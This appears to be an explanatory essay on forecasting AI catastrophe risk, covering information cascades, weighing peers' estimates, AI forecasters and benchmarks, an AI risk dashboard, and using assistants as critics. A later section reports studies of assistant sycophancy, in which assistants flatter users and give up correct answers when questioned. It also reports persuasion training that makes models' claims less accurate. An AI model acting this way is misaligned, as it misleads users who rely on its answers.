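In 2011, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's individual answers on others, and no one else's answers on the rest.

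After the students saw other answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. An outsider who saw a dozen confident people nearly agreeing would have thought the answer more certain than it was.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that the individual students had benefited, because their own answers moved closer to the truth on average. Copying can improve a person's own answer while making it less useful to everyone else.

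Good Judgment Project volunteers who talked to their teammates were more accurate than those who worked alone, probably because they exchanged facts and arguments as well as numbers. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that social influence made a group's average estimate more accurate when everyone had equal influence. When one person had far more connections than the rest, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was right. A few well-known people have that kind of influence in debates about AI risk.

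### One opinion counted three times

An information cascade, which economists described in 1992, occurs when people sensibly copy those before them and so add no information of their own. Suppose each person has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, and the first two people publicly choose A. A third person whose own evidence points to B should still choose A, because the odds in its favour are 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1. Everyone after her faces the same calculation. The first two people will both be wrong one time in nine, and everyone after them will then be wrong too.

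In conversation, people can make the mistake without any such logic. A researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, so her odds are 0.11. Her friend Ana has read an unpublished safety paper and thinks it triples the odds. Ana tells Ben and Carla, who trust her and triple theirs. The researcher then meets all three, and each reports having recently become three times as worried. If she treats them as independent witnesses, she gets

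0.11 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or 75%

There is only one paper and one reader, so the most she should do is multiply by three once:

0.11 × 3 = 0.33, or 25%

The error can also spread back to Ana, who may hear that the researcher has reached 75% and take this as confirmation of her own reading. Reassurance spreads the same way, as when three colleagues at a laboratory all stop worrying because one respected engineer did.

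The remedy is to ask each person what they thought before talking to anyone else and what they have seen for themselves. Ben and Carla would have to say they had seen nothing.

### Keeping two numbers

A person can avoid starting cascades by keeping two estimates. The first, often called an independent impression, is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence she has examined herself. The second, her all-things-considered view, also takes into account what other people believe. People in the effective altruism movement have popularised the distinction.

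The researcher who puts the risk at 20% respects the judgment of a colleague who puts it at 2%. If she weights the two estimates equally and treats both as noisy guesses at the same odds, the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 7%. She should tell other people "20% on my own reasoning, about 7% once I allow for people who disagree". If she told them only the 7%, they would be counting her colleague's opinion without knowing it.

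Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% on her own reasoning, and at 7% after taking other forecasters' views into account. She should use the 7% when deciding where to work or how to vote. The 20% is more useful in a discussion or a survey, where the organisers want to combine separate judgments. Few surveys ask which kind of estimate a person is giving, so nobody knows how much of the agreement within any group comes from members adjusting to one another.

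### What an equal deserves

Philosophers disagree about whether a forecaster should give an equally capable colleague's judgment the same weight as her own. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Most people agree that both should now be much less sure, and that neither should assume the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defended a general version of this, the equal weight view, in 2007. It holds that when a person disagrees with someone she had considered her equal, she should think herself no more likely to be right.

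Thomas Kelly objects that Elga's advice to move halfway toward a peer's answer ignores the quality of the reasoning. If two friends add the same numbers and only one does it correctly, the evidence supports that friend's answer, and that friend has no reason to move. Elga's side can reply that both friends feel sure they added correctly, so neither can use Kelly's advice to decide what to do.

The harder question about AI is who counts as an equal. Elga noted that in a dispute like the one over abortion, each side thinks the other is wrong about many connected questions, so neither regarded the other as an equal to begin with. Disputes about AI risk are often similar. A worried researcher and a sceptic may each think the other is wrong about how fast AI will improve, whether models can deceive and how governments will react. Each could then dismiss the other's estimate without breaking the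 equal weight rule.

Because of the bias blind spot, a forecaster who judges a colleague by his view on the disputed question will find it too easy to ignore him. It is fairer to judge him on things that don't depend on the dispute, such as his scored forecasts, his knowledge of the technology and his willingness to admit past mistakes. If he does as well as she does on those, she should move her estimate a long way towards his, even if his conclusion seems absurd to her. He is also only one of the people who disagree with her. Choosing whose estimates to average is like choosing a reference class, so she should list the people before she looks at their estimates.

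### AI forecasters in late 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that makes it search for sources, divide the question into parts and combine several attempts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and estimated a 7% chance. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on the same evidence, so it doesn't show that any of them is right.

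The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test with questions drawn from forecasting sites, betting markets, and data series such as share prices. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best came from the company Cassi AI.

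Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general chatbots a little over 61. Harford calls the top scores a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.311², or about 0.097. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that score by always answering 89% or 11%, and would match ordinary people by always answering 83% or 17%.

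The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions they never answered. Good Judgment adds in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right that teamwork helps.

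The AI systems may also owe part of their score to human crowds. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on some questions, and the predictions of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants in August. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not beat it either. A researcher who consults both an AI forecaster and a betting market may therefore be counting the market's forecast twice.

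Testing AI forecasters on past events can leak the answers, because a model may find them in its training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. Live contests, such as those run by the forecasting site Metaculus, avoid it. In the latest one, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the gap was 20 points. But a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, which shows that adding weak forecasters to an average can make it worse.

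People can also no longer count on winning open forecasting contests. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he has changed his mind. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the question, but contest results support his new view. AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August and finished first and second in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

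### A dashboard of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a weekly dashboard of AI forecasts, in September 2026. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

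The institute asks each model for the probability of defined events over periods from six months to 2100. An AI catastrophe, for example, is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its immediate cause. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of key sources. The institute publishes the median of the four answers. The table compares the September forecasts with those of the institute's expert panel in May and June.

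| By the end of | AI catastrophe: models | AI catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe from any cause: models | Catastrophe from any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Subtracting medians is only a rough guide, but it puts the probability of a non-AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, so most of their disagreement is about AI.

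Three of the four models gave similar estimates for 2050, between 4.5% and 7.5%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. Only Opus 5 was much more optimistic, at 1.5%. The median was 6%, so the middle two estimates must add up to 12%, and since neither can exceed 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. The three similar estimates deserve far less weight than three independent ones would, because the models learned from much the same text and searched the same web.

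The conditional forecasts show how the risk estimates change with faster AI progress. Each model first predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risks again, assuming a top score that it estimates has only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under this assumption, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise an estimate of 0.47% to 0.67%.

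The averaging rule for written predictions applies here too. If a factor of 1.42 were typical of the faster half of possible outcomes, the slower half would have to average a factor of 0.58, or about 0.27%, for the overall figure to stay at 0.47%. Anyone can check an assistant the same way by asking for the two conditional forecasts and the overall one, each in a separate conversation.

### What a good record cannot show

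ForecastBench and Metaculus mostly score questions that resolve within months. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May. Success on these questions does not validate a forecast for 2050, and waiting until the end of 2030 would add little evidence. The experts' probability of a catastrophe by then is 0.3% and the models' is 0.47%, so if none occurred, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' forecast would be only 1.002.

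When disasters are rare, worse forecasters can also have better track records. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which would take 50 years to arrive on average. Until it happens, forecasters who say roughly 0% will have a better record than those who correctly say 2%. Even if it happens in year 50, the two groups' total Brier penalties will be almost the same, at 1 and 0.98 respectively.

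Some kinds of question have hardly been tested. Alexander (2026) lists several in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* after talking to staff at the institute, and the dashboard depends on all those below.

- **Conditional questions** ask what will happen if something else does. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that models were still worse at them than top superforecasters. The factor of 1.42 is an answer to a conditional question.
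- **Causal questions** ask what a change would bring about. A bad economy might make a party win an election and then continue afterwards, so a forecast that the economy will be bad if the party wins doesn't show that the party harms it. Similarly, high scores on the capabilities index might go with higher risk because both come from a reckless race between companies, and slowing the scores alone might then achieve little. The institute is testing models on the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.
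- **Questions about AI progress** have caught out even the best forecasters. Top human and AI forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some experts told Alexander that they do not think there is a special problem here.

If AI models still underestimate AI progress, their own conditional forecasts imply that they also underestimate the risk. Other errors could push their risk estimates the opposite way, and nobody has measured the net effect of all these errors. Nor has anyone shown that people who forecast the short run accurately also judge the long run well. The 2022 tournament found no such link.

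It is sensible to treat the dashboard as one more opinion. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 3% could combine that estimate with the experts' 2% and the models' 6%, counting the four models as one forecast. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.3%. The dashboard would matter more to someone at 0.01% or 60%, who would need to explain why both the experts and the models are so far from their estimate. It may be most useful for tracking changes over time. If the figure tripled in a month with the same four models forecasting, their rationales would be worth reading to find out why.

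### AI as an adviser

Researchers have also tested whether AI improves people's own forecasts. In 2023, Lippert and colleagues asked 223 participants at the University of Auckland to predict the results of the workplace experiment, then let them revise their predictions with help from either a GPT-4 chatbot or a web search. The chatbot group's median error fell from 0.27 to 0.23. The web group's fell from 0.30 to 0.28, which could have been chance, but the chatbot group's improvement was not significantly larger.

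GPT-4 on its own had a median error of 0.09, far lower than that of people who could consult it. Those people either ignored much of its output or asked it the wrong questions. GPT-4's answers to the same prompt varied, and the average of 50 had an error of 0.03, so it is worth asking the same question several times in new conversations and averaging the answers.

In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with one of three AI assistants. The first followed superforecasters' methods, the second was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates, and the third, used for comparison, was a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with either of the first two were 24% to 28% more accurate than the comparison group. Even the overconfident assistant helped, perhaps because the conversation brought up useful facts or made people think for longer.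 When the researchers left out one unusual question, the gain was 41% with the first assistant and 29% with the second.

Conversations with AI can also change firmly held beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4 Turbo, people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model tailored its replies to the evidence each person gave. A professional fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of its claims as true.

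An AI that can persuade people to correct their errors could also persuade them of false claims. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Feeling persuaded by an assistant is therefore weak evidence that its argument is good.

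### Why an assistant may agree with you

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five leading assistants. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user merely questioned them. The researchers traced part of the problem to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

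Newer models may behave better, but a user can test them for sycophancy. She asks for the probability of an AI catastrophe in two new conversations, saying in one that she is a sceptic and in the other that she is very worried. If the answers are 3% and 25%, the odds differ elevenfold, and the assistant is mostly reflecting the opinion she states.

Hiding her view from an assistant does not make its answer independent, because models learn from the same essays, interviews and forum posts that shaped human opinion about AI risk. The assistant may repeat an argument from her own field in different words. If one popular essay influenced her, her colleague and the model, she has the same problem as with Ana, Ben and Carla. The dashboard's forecasts could even influence later ones, because next week's models can search the web and find this week's forecasts.

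AI companies also have an interest in what their models forecast about AI risk. A company might gain from a model that calms users about its products, or from one that makes AI sound immensely powerful. The evidence here doesn't show that any company has trained a model to skew its estimates, and the models with the highest and lowest risk estimates on the dashboard both come from companies with a great deal to lose. Still, Harford is uneasy about forecasting systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. Comparing models from competing companies helps expose a single company's bias, but not a bias the whole industry shares.

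### Using an assistant as a critic

An assistant is probably more useful for finding flaws in an argument than for supplying a number, because a user can check a flaw for herself. The following procedure reduces the hazards, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Write down an estimate and the main reasons for it before opening the assistant.
2. Turn off the assistant's memory of earlier chats, if it has one, and start a new conversation. Define the event and date without revealing a view.
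3. Ask for the strongest case that the risk is high and, in a separate conversation, the strongest case that it is low. Request sources and open the important ones.
4. Repeat this with models from at least two companies.
5. Paste in the written reasons as the work of a stranger, and ask which step is weakest. Then do the same with a summary of the opposite view, to see whether the criticism is equally severe.
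6. Revise the estimate only for arguments that survive checking, and write down which ones they were.

Harford compares asking for a forecast to having an AI write an essay, since in both cases the user misses the thinking involved in doing the work. He also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

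Suppose the researcher whose estimate is 20% follows the steps. Three models give 6%, 9% and 15% for the same event, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 9%. When she shows them her reasons as if they were a stranger's, two of the models point out that two of the four studies she relies on used the same test scenarios. She checks the studies, confirms this, and lowers her estimate to 15%.

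The 15% is her new independent impression, because she checked the criticism herself. The models' 9% belongs only in her all-things-considered view, where she counts it as one opinion. This is the view she should act on. Giving equal weight to her own 15%, her colleague's 2% and the models' 9% leaves it at about 7%, where it was before, although the models have improved her argument.
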